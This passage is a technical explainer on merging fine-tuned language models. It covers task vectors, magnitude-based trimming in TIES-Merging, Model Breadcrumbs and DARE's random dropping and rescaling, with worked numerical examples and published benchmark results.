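# Keeping the Largest Weight Changes When Merging Models, and When This Loses Capabilities

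## What model merging does and why the size of a weight change is used as a guide

Model merging combines several trained neural networks into one by doing arithmetic on their weights, the numbers (billions of them in a large language model) that determine how a network turns an input into an output. Merging involves no training. Someone who has one model that writes good code and another that writes good German can run both, or merge them into one network that costs no more to run than either model alone (Song and Zheng, 2026, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*). But the merged network may write worse code than the first model and worse German than the second, and how much worse depends a good deal on the arithmetic.

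Companies that build language models merge partly for organisational reasons. *Command A* (2025) describes how separate teams at Cohere each trained an expert for one capability, with their own data and settings. The company then took a weighted average of the experts. T-Tech's motive was more technical. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trained one expert for following instructions, one for calling outside software and one for general chat, then merged them into a model that serves 116 million requests a month. A single model trained on all three objectives at once scored 60.88 on a Russian test of software calls, against 65.96 for the merge. It nearly matched the merge only with a better starting point and 1.7 times the training budget. Another way to combine specialist models is to collect their answers and train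 one model on them, as the Chinese lab DeepSeek does, according to *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026).

Hobbyists also merge models from Hugging Face, the largest public model repository. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) estimates that merged language models there have 30% more influence than comparable unmerged ones, measured by downloads of the models people derive from each model.

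### Fine-tuning, the base model and the task vector

Fine-tuning takes a model that has already had its long, general training and trains it further on something narrower, such as worked mathematics problems. The starting model is the base model, and each fine-tuned model that goes into a merge is a parent model. Over many small updates, fine-tuning moves the weights away from their starting values. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) named the full list of these changes the task vector. It is the parent's weights minus the base model's weights, with one number per weight.

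With four weights and invented numbers, the subtraction looks like this:

| Weight | Base | Parent A | Parent B | Task vector A | Task vector B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.52 | +0.40 | +0.02 |
| 2 | −1.20 | −1.21 | −1.20 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.05 | −0.27 | +0.02 | −0.30 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.80 | 2.10 | −0.20 | +0.10 |

The magnitude of an entry is its absolute value, so parent A's change to weight 4 has a magnitude of 0.20. The norm is the length of the whole vector, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This is √(0.16 + 0.0001 + 0.0004 + 0.04), or about 0.45, for A and about 0.32 for B. Adding task vector A back to the base model returns parent A exactly, so the subtraction itself loses no information.

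### Why the parents must share a base model

Merging combines weights that have the same position in each network. The units in a layer have no natural order, and shuffling them along with their connections doesn't change what the network computes. So if two networks were trained from different random starting weights, unit 17 in one may do the same job as unit 502 in the other. Averaging these networks mixes unrelated parts, and Song and Zheng describe the usual result as a catastrophic drop in performance. Models fine-tuned from the same base model avoid this because each unit starts with the same job in every model and mostly keeps it.

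The distance between the parent models also matters. Training lowers the loss, a number that measures the model's errors, and fine-tuned copies of one base model tend to stay in the same region of low loss, called a loss basin. Song and Zheng show that, for two parents, the averaged model's loss exceeds the average of the parents' losses by at most (L/8) × (distance between the parents)², where L limits how sharply the loss can curve. Doubling the distance makes this limit four times as large. This is a worst case, and a merge can do much better.

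A shared base model is necessary for merging but not sufficient. *Model Merging* (2026) treats it as a precondition and draws all 27 of its language models from one base, Mistral-7B. *MergeBench* (2025) reports that even models with the same pre-trained origin can be incompatible, for instance because their makers changed the tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces a model reads. At Cohere, some experts used special tokens for software calls that the other experts had never trained on, and the company got much better merges once every expert started from one general instruction-following model. In a pipeline like Cohere's or T-Tech's, the shared checkpoint serves as the base model. Subtracting the original pre-trained model instead would include the common training in every task vector and make the parents seem to agree more than they do.

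The base of a downloaded model can be hard to identify. Fewer than 30% of the models on Hugging Face are listed with the model they came from, according to the *Atlas* count.

### Averaging and task arithmetic

Simple averaging adds up the parents, weight by weight, and divides by their number n:

merged = (parent 1 + … + parent n) / n

Every parent equals the base model plus its own task vector, so the same merge can be written as a change to the base:

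merged = base + (1/n) × (task vector 1 + … + task vector n)

Task arithmetic, the method of Ilharco and colleagues, replaces 1/n with a number that the person merging is free to choose, the scaling factor λ (lambda):

merged = base + λ × (task vector 1 + … + task vector n)

Weight 1 in the table shows the problem with scaling each parent's change by 1/n. Parent A moved the weight from 0.50 to 0.90, while parent B moved it only to 0.52. Their average is 0.71, which keeps about half of A's change. With ten parents, nine of which barely changed the weight, the average would keep about a tenth. If A's skill depended on the full change, the merged model has lost some of that skill, even though no parent moved the weight in the opposite direction.

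Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023) looked for this effect in real task vectors in *TIES-MERGING*, which introduced a recipe that trims small changes and settles conflicts in favor of the larger total. They grouped weights by how many parents had changed them strongly. When only one parent had changed a weight strongly, the plain average was often small because the other parents' minor changes diluted it. Averaging also shrinks the whole vector. In the table, the average of the two task vectors has a norm of about 0.26, smaller than either A's or B's. Ilharco and colleagues found that task vectors for different tasks are typically close to perpendicular. The average of n perpendicular vectors of equal norm has 1/√n of that norm, or about 35% for eight parents.

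A larger λ preserves more of A's change. At λ = 1, weight 1 becomes 0.92, which keeps the change in full. But if four parents had each moved a weight by +0.40, λ = 1 would move it by +1.60, to a value that none of them used. The same λ applies to both kinds of weight, and people generally choose it by testing values on held-out examples. Without that testing, the merged model can perform poorly. Yadav and colleagues merged eight fine-tuned copies of a small image model, whose separate accuracies averaged 90.5%. Simple averaging gave 65.8%, task arithmetic with the recommended λ of 0.4 gave 60.4%, and task arithmetic with a tuned λ gave 70.1%. On seven language tasks with the text model T5-large, the recommended λ did far better than averaging, 73.5% against 59.6%, but the separate models averaged 88.8%.

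Those gaps are the reason to treat weights differently from one another. If we could identify which parents' changes matter for each weight, we could leave the other changes out of the sum so that they don't dilute or cancel the ones that matter.

### From small weights to small weight changes

Researchers usually judge which weight changes matter by their size, a habit that comes from pruning, which deletes weights from a network to make it smaller and faster. Magnitude pruning deletes the weights closest to zero, on the assumption that weights with small absolute values have the least influence on the output (*A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning*, 2023). Researchers have discussed the method since the early 1990s. Hoefler, Alistarh and colleagues write in *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021), the survey that Yadav and colleagues cite for the method, that it "always fares surprisingly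 well". In the best-known demonstration, in 2015, Han and colleagues used it to cut the number of weights in two image networks, AlexNet and VGG16, by factors of 9 and 12 (*Methods for Pruning Deep Neural Networks*, 2020).

Merging, though, requires judging changes in weights, and a large weight may have changed very little. In parent A in the table, magnitude pruning would delete weight 3 first because its value, 0.05, is closest to zero. Ranking by change would first select weight 2, which is one of the largest weights in the model at −1.21 but moved by only 0.01. Hoefler and colleagues describe a variant of pruning that removes the weights that moved least during training. This is the same as magnitude pruning if training is assumed to start from all zeros. Merging measures changes from the base model instead, and removing a change means resetting the weight to its base value. *From Task-Specific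 Models to Unified Systems* (Ruan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explicitly states the assumption inherited from pruning that larger changes affect performance more and should be kept.

How good is the assumption? The same pruning survey writes the effect of a small disturbance δ on the loss as a slope term plus a curvature term, and at the end of successful training the slope is close to zero. Undoing one change of size δ then raises the parent's loss by roughly

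½ × curvature × δ²

where the curvature says how sensitive the loss is to that particular weight. If every weight were equally sensitive, ranking by size would be exactly right, one change at a time. They are not. A change of 0.40 to a weight with curvature 1 is worth 0.08 by this formula, and a change of 0.01 to a weight with curvature 5,000 is worth 0.25. Whether such sensitive weights are common enough to spoil the ranking is an empirical matter, and the formula also ignores the ways in which changes depend on each other.

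Pruning research gives mixed support for using size as a guide. *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* (2020) lists magnitude methods as common baselines that are competitive with more complex ones. On large language models, *Thanos* (2025) reports that magnitude pruning degrades badly once it removes a large fraction of the weights, and that methods which run a small sample of data through the network consistently do better. People who prune by size also usually retrain the network afterwards to recover its accuracy, while a plain merge has no such step. However, dropping a weight change in a merge is less drastic than pruning a weight, because it returns the weight to a value that worked in the base model instead of setting it to zero.

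Size is used mostly for practical reasons. It can be computed from two files of weights, without gradients (the derivatives of the loss used in training) or training data, which the makers of a downloaded model may never have released. An ordinary processor can do the subtracting, sorting and adding, with no GPU. *LLMTailor* (2026) describes MergeKit, a widely used merging program, as working only with weight files. The main alternatives need more than the weights. Fisher merging, for example, weights each parameter by an estimate of how sensitive the model's predictions are to it, which requires representative examples from each parent's task and the memory to compute gradients on them. Merging by size still takes held-out examples to choose λ well, and Cohere found that merging took little compute and that evaluating each candidate merge was the bottleneck.

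### Ranking inside one task vector and comparing between task vectors

Merging recipes use the size of a weight change for two purposes, which descriptions of the recipes often confuse. Trimming ranks the entries of one task vector by size and sets the smallest to zero. When two parents moved the same weight in opposite directions, recipes settle this sign conflict by comparing the sizes of the entries at that position in the two task vectors.

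Suppose a recipe keeps the larger half of the changes in each task vector from the table. It keeps the changes to weights 1 and 4 from A and to weights 3 and 4 from B. The parents conflict on weight 4, where A's change is −0.20 and B's is +0.10, and a rule that picks the larger change uses A's.

If every entry of task vector B is multiplied by ten, trimming still keeps weights 3 and 4, because rescaling a vector doesn't change the ranking within it. But the conflict on weight 4 becomes −0.20 against +1.00, so the merge now keeps B's value. Comparing sizes between vectors assumes that they share a common scale, which fine-tuning doesn't guarantee. A higher learning rate (bigger steps in training) or more training steps can make all of one parent's changes larger without making that parent a better guide to what weight 4 should be.

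Adding task vectors also favors larger changes, even when the recipe has no explicit rule for conflicts. In simple averaging and task arithmetic, changes of −0.20 and +0.10 sum to −0.10, so the merged weight moves in the direction with the larger total. DARE drops changes at random, regardless of size, and rescales the rest, although Ruan and colleagues classify it as "magnitude-based pruning". If the person merging then adds up the remaining changes, the parent with the larger changes still has more influence on the result.

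A milder form of the scale problem arises when ranking changes within a single vector. Pruning methods rank weights either globally, in one list for the whole network, or layerwise, with a separate list for each layer. If fine-tuning changed one layer's weights ten times as much as another's, a global ranking keeps mostly changes from the first layer and may return nearly all of the second to its base values. A layerwise ranking keeps the same share of changes in both layers.

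## Trimming the small changes

TIES-Merging first trims each parent's task vector separately, keeping the top k percent of its changes by magnitude and setting the rest to zero. The share kept is the density. Setting a change to zero returns that weight to its base value, and the remaining changes keep their original size. Because trimming happens before the task vectors are combined, parent B has no influence on which of parent A's changes are kept.

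The two task vectors below will serve as the example from here on. Each has five entries, in thousandths, so +4.0 means that fine-tuning raised the weight by 0.004. A density of 40% keeps two entries out of five:

| Weight | A | B | A after trimming | B after trimming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +4.0 | +0.5 | +4.0 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.2 | +0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | +1.5 | −2.0 | 0 | −2.0 |
| 4 | +0.3 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |
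| 5 | −3.0 | +3.5 | −3.0 | +3.5 |

Weights 2 and 4 go back to their base values. Before trimming, the parents had moved four of the five weights in opposite directions. Afterwards they conflict only on weight 5, which keeps both changes because each is among its parent's two largest.

### How small changes interfere with large ones

Fine-tuning slightly changes nearly every weight at every update, including weights that have little to do with the task. A task vector therefore contains many small changes that are closer to noise than to skill, and averaging them in dilutes other parents' large changes. On weight 1, a plain average of A's +4.0 and B's +0.5 is only +2.25. In *Resolving Interference When Merging Models*, Yadav, Tam and Choshen compare merging to a vote in which a parent may abstain. B's small change on weight 1 is close to an abstention, but a plain average counts it as a vote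 to leave the weight unchanged.

Adding the task vectors instead of averaging them avoids this dilution, but noise accumulates. Suppose nine other parents had each drifted by 0.5 on weight 1, up or down at random. Their drifts would typically sum to a change of about 1.5 (0.5 × √9), which is more than a third of A's change.

Setting the small changes to zero prevents dilution only if the merge also stops counting the trimmed parents in the average. TIES-Merging does this in a later step, where it divides by the number of parents that still have a change in the winning direction. On weight 1 only A is left, so the merged weight gets the full +4.0. If we trim B's +0.5 but still divide by the number of all parents, weight 1 moves by (4.0 + 0) / 2 = +2.0, which is less than the +2.25 it would move without trimming.

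Trimming can discard a change that a skill depends on. At weight 3, A's change of +1.5 thousandths falls below the cut, so the merged weight takes B's full change of −2.0 and ends up 3.5 thousandths from A's trained value. A plain average would have changed the weight by −0.25 and left it 1.75 from A's value. If A's skill depended on weight 3, trimming has made the merge worse for A than plain averaging would have. The case for trimming therefore depends on whether the discarded changes were noise.

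### Evidence from single models

Yadav and colleagues tested this on eleven tasks, each with its own task vector. They kept only the largest k percent of the changes in each vector, added them to the base model, and measured its performance on that vector's task. On average, keeping only the top 10% worked about as well as keeping all the changes.

That is better than the size of the discarded part would suggest. Under the squared formula for the loss increase from undoing a change, and with equally sensitive weights, the discarded entries' share of the vector's summed squares is a natural measure of what a trim removes. In the example, A's two surviving entries account for 25 of 27.4, or 91%. If the entries of a real task vector followed a bell curve, the top 10% would account for only about 44%, and keeping just those entries would undo more than half of the loss reduction from fine-tuning.

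The scores may have barely changed because real task vectors concentrate more of their length in a few entries than values drawn from a bell curve would, or because the small changes fall mostly on insensitive weights. The loss may also have risen without affecting the scores, since accuracy depends only on whether the right answer still ranks first.

In another test, Yadav and colleagues flipped the signs of changes instead of removing them, so that +4.0 would become −4.0. Performance collapsed when they flipped the largest 20 to 30% of the changes, but flipping the rest had little effect.

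Flipping a change alters the model more than trimming it does. Trimming A's +4.0 moves weight 1 by 4 thousandths from its trained value, while flipping moves it by 8, and the squared formula gives a value four times as large for twice the distance. A model that still works after most of its small changes are reversed should easily tolerate having them removed. This would be stronger support for trimming than the top-10% test if it came from a different kind of model.

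The sign test used adapters trained with (IA)³, a fine-tuning method that freezes the model's weights and trains a small set of extra multipliers, each of which turns one internal signal up or down. A multiplier starts at 1, which has no effect. If training moves it to 1.3, flipping the change makes it 0.7, and the model weakens a signal it had learned to strengthen. It isn't surprising that a few such reversals do severe damage, or that many multipliers near 1 hardly matter.

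Full fine-tuning differs because it changes billions of weights, thousands of which feed the same unit. If 4,000 changes of 0.1 all push a unit's input the same way, they add up to 400 when the inputs are equal, compared with 4.0 for a single large change. Trimming would remove all 4,000. Whether fine-tuning produces coordinated small changes like these has to be tested, but there is some evidence that small changes can matter.

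Both tests also evaluated each model alone and only on its own task. Trimming a parent's small changes may do little harm while its large ones are intact, but more once another parent has overwritten some of the large ones. If a parent fine-tuned for mathematics also learned a particular answer format, a mathematics score would not reflect the loss of that format. The tests also don't measure how much one parent's small changes harm another, which requires running the whole merge with and without the trim.

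The top-10% result also leaves open whether the largest tenth of the changes is enough because those changes are the largest. Testing this would require comparing them with another tenth chosen by a different rule. DARE's random dropping comes close to that comparison.

### How much to keep

Lowering the density removes noise and conflicts, and past some point it starts to remove skill. The example shows both effects:

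| Density | Kept from A | Kept from B | Sign conflicts left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +4.0 | +3.5 | none |
| 40% | +4.0, −3.0 | −2.0, +3.5 | weight 5 |
| 60% | +4.0, +1.5, −3.0 | +0.5, −2.0, +3.5 | weights 3 and 5 |
| 100% | all five | all five | weights 2, 3, 4 and 5 |

When 20% of the changes are kept, A and B no longer conflict, but only because the trim drops A's −3.0 on weight 5. That weight then moves by +3.5, which leaves it 6.5 thousandths from its value in A. When 60% are kept, B's +0.5 on weight 1 remains and again pulls the average down to +2.25.

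For TIES-Merging, Yadav and colleagues recommend keeping 20% of the entries. The researchers who introduced DARE tried keeping 50 to 90% when they ran TIES-Merging on language models with 13 billion weights. The version in FusionBench, a software library of merging methods, keeps 50% by default. If the entries follow a bell curve, keeping 50% of them preserves about 93% of the summed squares, and keeping 90% preserves more than 99.9%. Trimming at 90% therefore barely changes the task vector, although it still clears a tenth of the entries.

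The number of parents probably explains part of the spread. TIES-Merging was built for merging seven or more models, while most work on 13B models merges two or three. If each parent's surviving changes fell on random weights, then with eight parents at 20% density, two or more changes would overlap on about half of all weights. Three parents would reach that much overlap at 50% density. Real overlap is likely to be higher, because parents from the same base tend to change some of the same weights. Fewer parents still interfere less, so there is less reason to trim heavily.

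Trimming also shrinks the task vector, so a scaling factor λ tuned at one density will tend to be too small or too large at another. If the weight changes follow a bell curve, keeping the largest 20% leaves the vector with about 81% of its original norm. It makes sense to search over density and λ together.

For very large models, the choice of merging method may matter little. In *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?*, Yadav, Vu and colleagues (2024) ran 384 merges of Google's PaLM-2 models, using models of 1 to 64 billion weights and merging two to eight parents at a time. They compared plain averaging, task arithmetic, TIES-Merging, and DARE combined with TIES-Merging. When the parents were fine-tuned from a 64-billion-weight model that had already had general instruction training, all four methods gave similar results for every number of parents tested. They suspect that models this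 large have so much spare capacity, relative to the limited fine-tuning data, that trimming and conflict resolution help less.

The base model made a bigger difference than that. With task arithmetic, 8-billion-weight parents and the plain pre-trained model as the base, the merged model's score fell from 0.66 of the parents' own scores with two parents to 0.39 with eight. With an instruction-trained base, it fell only from 0.91 to 0.86. These results are for whole merging recipes, not the trim alone. They are also averages over many datasets, so the merged model could have lost much of one parent's ability without changing them much. Still, someone merging large models from a strong base should try plain averaging before tuning the density.

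Everyone else has to test candidate densities on held-out examples. For use when labeled examples aren't available, *M-Loss* (2026) proposes a measure of how compatible the parents are, computed from a small amount of unlabeled data. Its variant of the recipe, M-TIES, favors keeping parameters that score low on this measure and varies the amount of pruning accordingly. Unlike trimming by size, this requires data as well as the weight files.

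### One ranking for the model or one for each tensor

A model file stores its weights in hundreds of blocks called tensors, typically a few per layer. "Keep the top 20%" can mean keeping the largest 20% of changes across all the tensors or the largest 20% within each one.

The code that accompanied Yadav and colleagues' TIES-Merging ranks changes by size across the whole model. FusionBench's version does the same, joining all of a parent's tensors into one long vector and subtracting the base model's vector before trimming. Hugging Face's merging functions for LoRA adapters, which store a fine-tuning change compactly as a pair of small matrices, work on one tensor at a time. Hugging Face's *Model merge* documents a pruning function that takes a single tensor and a density, and the code multiplies the density by the number of entries in that tensor to decide how many to keep.

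Arcee AI's *mergekit* also works tensor by tensor. It avoids loading whole models into memory, so it can run on an ordinary processor or a graphics card with 8 GB. Ranking changes across a whole model is awkward on such machines. At four bytes per number, one task vector for a 13-billion-weight model takes 52 GB, and FusionBench's code holds the vectors of all the parents at once.

A user can check whether a program ranks changes within each tensor or across the whole model by merging a single parent into its base at 20% density and counting the changed weights in each tensor. If the program ranks within tensors, about 20% of the weights will have changed in every tensor that fine-tuning touched. The share will vary between tensors, often by a lot, if it ranks across the whole model.

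The difference appears even in moderate cases. If two tensors are the same size and have bell-curve changes that are on average twice as large in the first as in the second, a whole-model ranking at 20% density keeps about 34% of the first tensor's changes and about 6% of the second's. If the ratio is ten to one, it keeps 40% of the first tensor's changes and essentially none of the second's, even though the two sets of changes were trained together. If the second tensor is early in the network, later layers receive signals that differ from the ones they adapted to.

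Ranking changes across the whole model can be reasonable, because a tensor that fine-tuning hardly touched may have nothing to contribute. Ranking within tensors would still keep a fifth of that tensor's changes, including noise. But tensors also differ in the usual size of their weights. A change of 0.001 is large for a weight of 0.01 and tiny for a weight near 1, and a whole-model ranking treats the two as equal. Neither approach accounts for how many changes should be kept in a given tensor. mergekit lets users set parameters separately for groups of tensors, for example one density for the attention layers and another for the feed-forward layers, though they then have to find good values for each group.

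A density copied from a paper may not have the same effect in a different program. Yadav and colleagues recommend a density of 20%, but running mergekit at 20% keeps a different set of changes from the one behind the published results.

### Cutting the largest changes too

Model Breadcrumbs, a method that Davari and Belilovsky published in 2024, keeps only the mid-sized weight changes. Ruan and colleagues describe it as applying two thresholds to each layer's changes, one that removes the small ones and one that removes large outliers.

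In the example, suppose it removes the largest change and the two smallest from each task vector. A keeps +1.5 and −3.0, and B keeps +0.5 and −2.0. Weight 1 loses A's +4.0, which the TIES trim would keep, and moves by B's +0.5, which the TIES trim would remove as noise. On a layer with millions of weights, one would remove a much smaller share of the weights at the top, but even a small share can matter if size is what counts. On a bell curve, the largest 1% of changes hold about 8% of the summed squares, slightly more than the smallest half combined. By the reasoning behind TIES-Merging, removing that 1% should do more damage than removing the smallest half.

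Breadcrumbs is based on the idea that extreme changes are often noise as well, or are at least risky to carry into a merge. A few very large entries account for much of the distance between the parents, and the further apart the parents are, the weaker the guarantee that a point between them has a low loss. Ruan and colleagues say the method gives consistent results across tasks and needs less tuning than earlier recipes.

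The sign-flip test showed that the top 20 to 30% of changes are essential as a block, but the most extreme 1% could still be expendable or even harmful. To find out for a particular parent, one can remove only that 1% and run the parent on its own task.

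## Dropping changes at random and rescaling the rest

One way to test whether the largest changes matter because they are large is to keep the same number of changes but choose them at random. *Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called DARE (Drop And REscale). DARE sets each entry of a task vector to zero with probability p, the drop rate, and multiplies every surviving entry by 1/(1−p). Neither step depends on the size of the change, so a change of 0.004 is as likely to be dropped as one of 0.0001, and if both survive, both are multiplied by the same factor.

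At p = 0.6 the factor is 2.5. Two random draws from parent A might look like this, again in thousandths:

| Weight | A | Trimming at 40% | DARE, draw 1 | DARE, draw 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +4.0 | +4.0 | 0 | +10.0 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | +1.5 | 0 | +3.75 | 0 |
| 4 | +0.3 | 0 | 0 | +0.75 |
| 5 | −3.0 | −3.0 | 0 | 0 |

Draw 1 loses both of the changes that trimming would keep. Draw 2 keeps the largest one but pushes the weight 6 thousandths past its trained value. Ruan and colleagues write that the rescaling maintains the survivors' original magnitude, but this is wrong for any single entry because at p = 0.9 each survivor becomes ten times as large. Rescaling preserves the sum of the changes only on average. A's five changes add up to +2.6, and the two draws add up to +3.25 and +10.75, but the mean sum over all possible draws is exactly +2.6.

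### Why the average output doesn't change

A unit in a network multiplies each of its inputs x by a weight and adds up the products. If fine-tuning changed weight j by δⱼ, the unit's output is

base output + (δ₁x₁ + δ₂x₂ + … + δₙxₙ)

and the part in brackets is everything that fine-tuning contributed. Suppose we drop each change with probability p and multiply the survivors by some factor γ. Each δⱼ then becomes γδⱼ with probability 1−p and zero otherwise, so its average value is (1−p)γδⱼ. The average output is

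base output + (1−p)γ × (δ₁x₁ + … + δₙxₙ)

Choosing γ = 1/(1−p) makes the two factors cancel, so the average output equals the parent's output. Yu and colleagues give this proof, which holds for any changes and any inputs because the choice of which changes to drop doesn't depend on either.

Dropping without rescaling (γ = 1) shrinks the fine-tuned part to (1−p) of its size, so at p = 0.9 the result is roughly the base model with a tenth of the fine-tuning added. Yu and colleagues compared the internal signals of WizardMath-7B, a mathematics model with 7 billion weights, before and after the drop, using a similarity score that equals 1 when the signals point in the same direction. With rescaling, the similarity stayed above 0.95 in every layer even at p = 0.9. Without it, the similarity fell to about 0.85 at p = 0.5 and 0.68 at p = 0.9.

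### The variance the proof leaves out

The proof is about the mean over many random draws, and someone who merges models makes one draw. Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *DARE the Extreme*, worked out how far a single draw can stray. An entry δ becomes δ/(1−p) with probability 1−p, so the mean of its square is δ²/(1−p). Subtracting the square of its mean, δ², gives the variance:

variance = δ² × p/(1−p)

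| Drop rate p | Factor on survivors | Variance added to each entry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.11 × δ² |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 × δ² |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 × δ² |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 × δ² |

The errors of different entries are independent, so they partly cancel in a unit's output. In the example from the discussion of trimming, 4,000 changes of 0.1 all push a unit the same way and add up to 400. DARE at p = 0.9 keeps about 400 of them at 1.0 each, so the sum is still about 400, with a typical error of 19. At p = 0.99 it keeps about 40 at 10 each, and the typical error is 63. DARE distorts a single change of 4.0 much more, relative to its size, because at p = 0.9 it deletes the change nine times out of ten and otherwise turns it into 40.

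The squared errors in a DARE model's weights add up to p/(1−p) times the squared norm of the task vector, so at p = 0.9 the model is three times as far from its parent as the base model is. If each weight affected the loss independently, as in the squared formula for undoing a change, DARE at 90% would do nine times as much damage as removing the fine-tuning entirely. In practice it often does very little. To the extent that the loss is quadratic around the parent, most of the gains from fine-tuning must therefore come from many changes acting together. These joint effects are hardly disturbed by random errors and can't be found by ranking individual changes by size.

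### How much can go

Yu and colleagues applied DARE to Wizard models with 7 to 70 billion weights, which had been trained on example answers to follow instructions, solve mathematics problems or write code. They also tested two much smaller models, BERT and RoBERTa. Dropping 90% of the changes usually reduced performance only slightly in both groups. When 99% were dropped, the mathematics model with 70 billion weights still performed well, but the versions with 7 and 13 billion failed.

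Yu and colleagues conclude that larger models tolerate higher drop rates. Averaging over more inputs can explain only part of this. A unit in the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 typically has 8,192 inputs, against 4,096 in the smallest version. This cuts the relative error by a factor of about 1.4 if all the changes push the same way, but raising the drop rate p from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the error by a factor of 3.3. Even WizardLM-70B, an instruction-following model based on the largest Llama 2, fell sharply at p = 0.9 on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended requests. Yu and colleagues suggest that general instruction following depends on more changes working together than mathematics does.

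Deng and colleagues tested other models and found larger losses. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, MetaMath-7B scored 65.50 with all its changes, 58.22 with 95% of them dropped and 0.00 with 99% dropped. With 95% dropped, Abel-7B fell from 58.32 to 37.30, and a model with half a billion weights fell from 42.00 to zero.

### Why DARE needs small changes

The error in a unit's output grows in proportion to the size of the changes, while the base model's contribution stays the same. When the changes are small, the output can therefore tolerate a large relative error in them. If every change is 0.0002, dropping nine in ten and multiplying the rest by ten still moves no weight more than 0.002 from its base value.

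The clearest failure that Yu and colleagues report comes from subtracting the wrong base model. WizardCoder-Python-13B is a fine-tuned version of Code Llama, which is Llama 2 trained further on 500 billion tokens (word pieces) of mostly code. Measured against Code Llama, WizardCoder's changes are usually within 0.0002 of zero. When they subtracted Llama 2 instead, many changes exceeded 0.01, and dropping only 10% of the changes lowered the model's score from 63.41 to 0.0 on HumanEval and from 55.4 to 0.0 on MBPP, both coding tests.

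The variance formula accounts for this. For a change of 0.01 at p = 0.1, the added variance is 0.11 × 0.01², about 30 times what a change of 0.0002 receives at p = 0.9. Dropping a tenth of the changes against the wrong base therefore adds much more noise than dropping nine tenths against the right one, even though WizardCoder was the same in both tests. Using the wrong base is an easy mistake to make because so few public models list their origin. One quick check is to look at the typical size of the changes before merging. Yu and colleagues give 0.002 as a rough upper limit for DARE.

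Deng and colleagues had the same problem with MetaMath-llema-7B, whose changes from Llama 2 average 0.017, about 24 times those of MetaMath-7B. It scored 64.50 on GSM8K with no changes dropped, 51.00 with 10% dropped and 0.00 with 30% dropped. Its squared changes are about 560 times as large as MetaMath-7B's, so the variance at p = 0.1 is roughly 62 times MetaMath-7B's typical squared change. MetaMath-7B did fairly well when the variance was 19 times that size (p = 0.95) and collapsed when it was 99 times (p = 0.99). At p = 0.3, the variance for MetaMath-llema-7B is 239 times, well above the level at which MetaMath-7B collapsed. This comparison uses mean sizes and two different models, but it suggests that variance, not the drop rate itself, predicts the failure.

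Applying DARE to the weights themselves instead of the changes can cause an extreme loss of capability. Dropping 10% of WizardMath-13B's weights lowered its GSM8K score from 64.22 to 0.38.

A few inputs can also be so large that the errors no longer average out. In MetaMath-llema, the internal signals are far larger at certain positions than elsewhere. Random dropping treats the changes attached to these positions alike, but removing only those attached to one of them lowered the model's GSM8K score by 16.5 points, while removing those attached to two others lowered it by at most 2 points.

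### Using a smaller factor

The factor 1/(1−p) keeps the average correct but produces a large variance. A smaller factor makes the fine-tuned contribution too weak on average but less noisy, which works better at very high drop rates. At p = 0.99, Deng and colleagues found that the best factor for a BERT model that judges the sentiment of film reviews was about 30, rather than the 100 given by 1/(1−p). The smaller factor preserves only 30% of the fine-tuned contribution on average, but it raised accuracy from 51.00% to about 86%, compared with 90.25% for the unpruned model.

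The gains on language models were also large. At p = 0.99, a smaller, tuned factor raised MetaMath-7B's score on GSM8K from zero with standard DARE to 34.87, and raised a version with 13 billion weights from zero to 44.73. Both scores are still far below those of the intact models, 65.50 and 72.32. At p = 0.9 the smaller factor raised the 13-billion-weight model's score by less than two points, so it matters mainly to people who want very small files. The factor can be chosen using labelled examples, or using one batch of unlabelled text to find the factor that changes the last layer's output least.

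Someone who controls the fine-tuning can keep the changes small during training. Deng and colleagues did this by adding a penalty on the distance from the base model. At p = 0.99, the sentiment model then scored 88.17%, and a BERT model that judges whether sentences are grammatical scored 57.24 instead of 4.25. The drop rate and rescaling factor were the same as in standard DARE, so this strongly supports the variance explanation.

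DARE can work poorly on LoRA adapters, which many hobbyists share. An adapter holds far fewer numbers than a full task vector, so the errors from random dropping average out less. When Deng and colleagues applied DARE directly to an adapter's entries at p = 0.9, accuracy on film reviews fell from 94.27% to 48.05%. Tuning the rescaling factor brought it back to 90.25%.

### Random dropping against trimming by size

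Trimming adds no random error, but it removes the small changes' combined contribution to every unit, leaving a constant shortfall that grows with the share removed. DARE has no shortfall on average, but its random error grows in proportion to the size of the changes. It also pushes the surviving weights past their trained values, which can be a long way when the changes are large, whereas trimming moves weights no further than back to their base values. We should therefore expect DARE to work better when changes are small and trimming to work better when they are large, and the test results match this.

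| Model and share dropped | Intact | Trimming by size | DARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-7B, 95% | 65.50 | 22.82 | 58.22 |
| WizardMath-7B, 95% | 54.90 | 12.00 | 47.10 |
| MetaMath-llema-7B, 10% | 64.50 | 63.00 | 51.00 |
| MetaMath-llema-7B, 30% | 64.50 | 61.00 | 0.00 |

These are GSM8K scores from Deng and colleagues. Yu and colleagues also found that DARE beat trimming in most cases, with a larger gap at higher drop rates.

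The finding that the top 10% of changes do about as well as all of them does not hold for every task. In Deng and colleagues' BERT models, keeping only the top 10% fully preserved sentiment accuracy, but it cut the score for spotting paraphrases from 85.01 to 66.14 and the grammar score from 56.24 to 37.47.

Large changes still matter more than small ones. On MetaMath-llema, randomly dropping 30% of the changes without rescaling scored 6.50, while trimming the smallest 30% scored 61.00. DARE works on other models because the changes it keeps are a representative sample, so scaling them up approximates the full set.

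This also explains why rescaling doesn't work after trimming by size. Yu and colleagues tried multiplying the remaining changes by 1/(1−p). At p = 0.7, this lowered the scores of their 7-billion-weight models from 46.70 to 0.37 on GSM8K, from 43.85 to 10.61 on AlpacaEval and from 21.34 to 3.05 on HumanEval.

The largest changes are not a fair sample, so the factor overcorrects. If the changes follow a bell curve, the numbers at p = 0.7 are:

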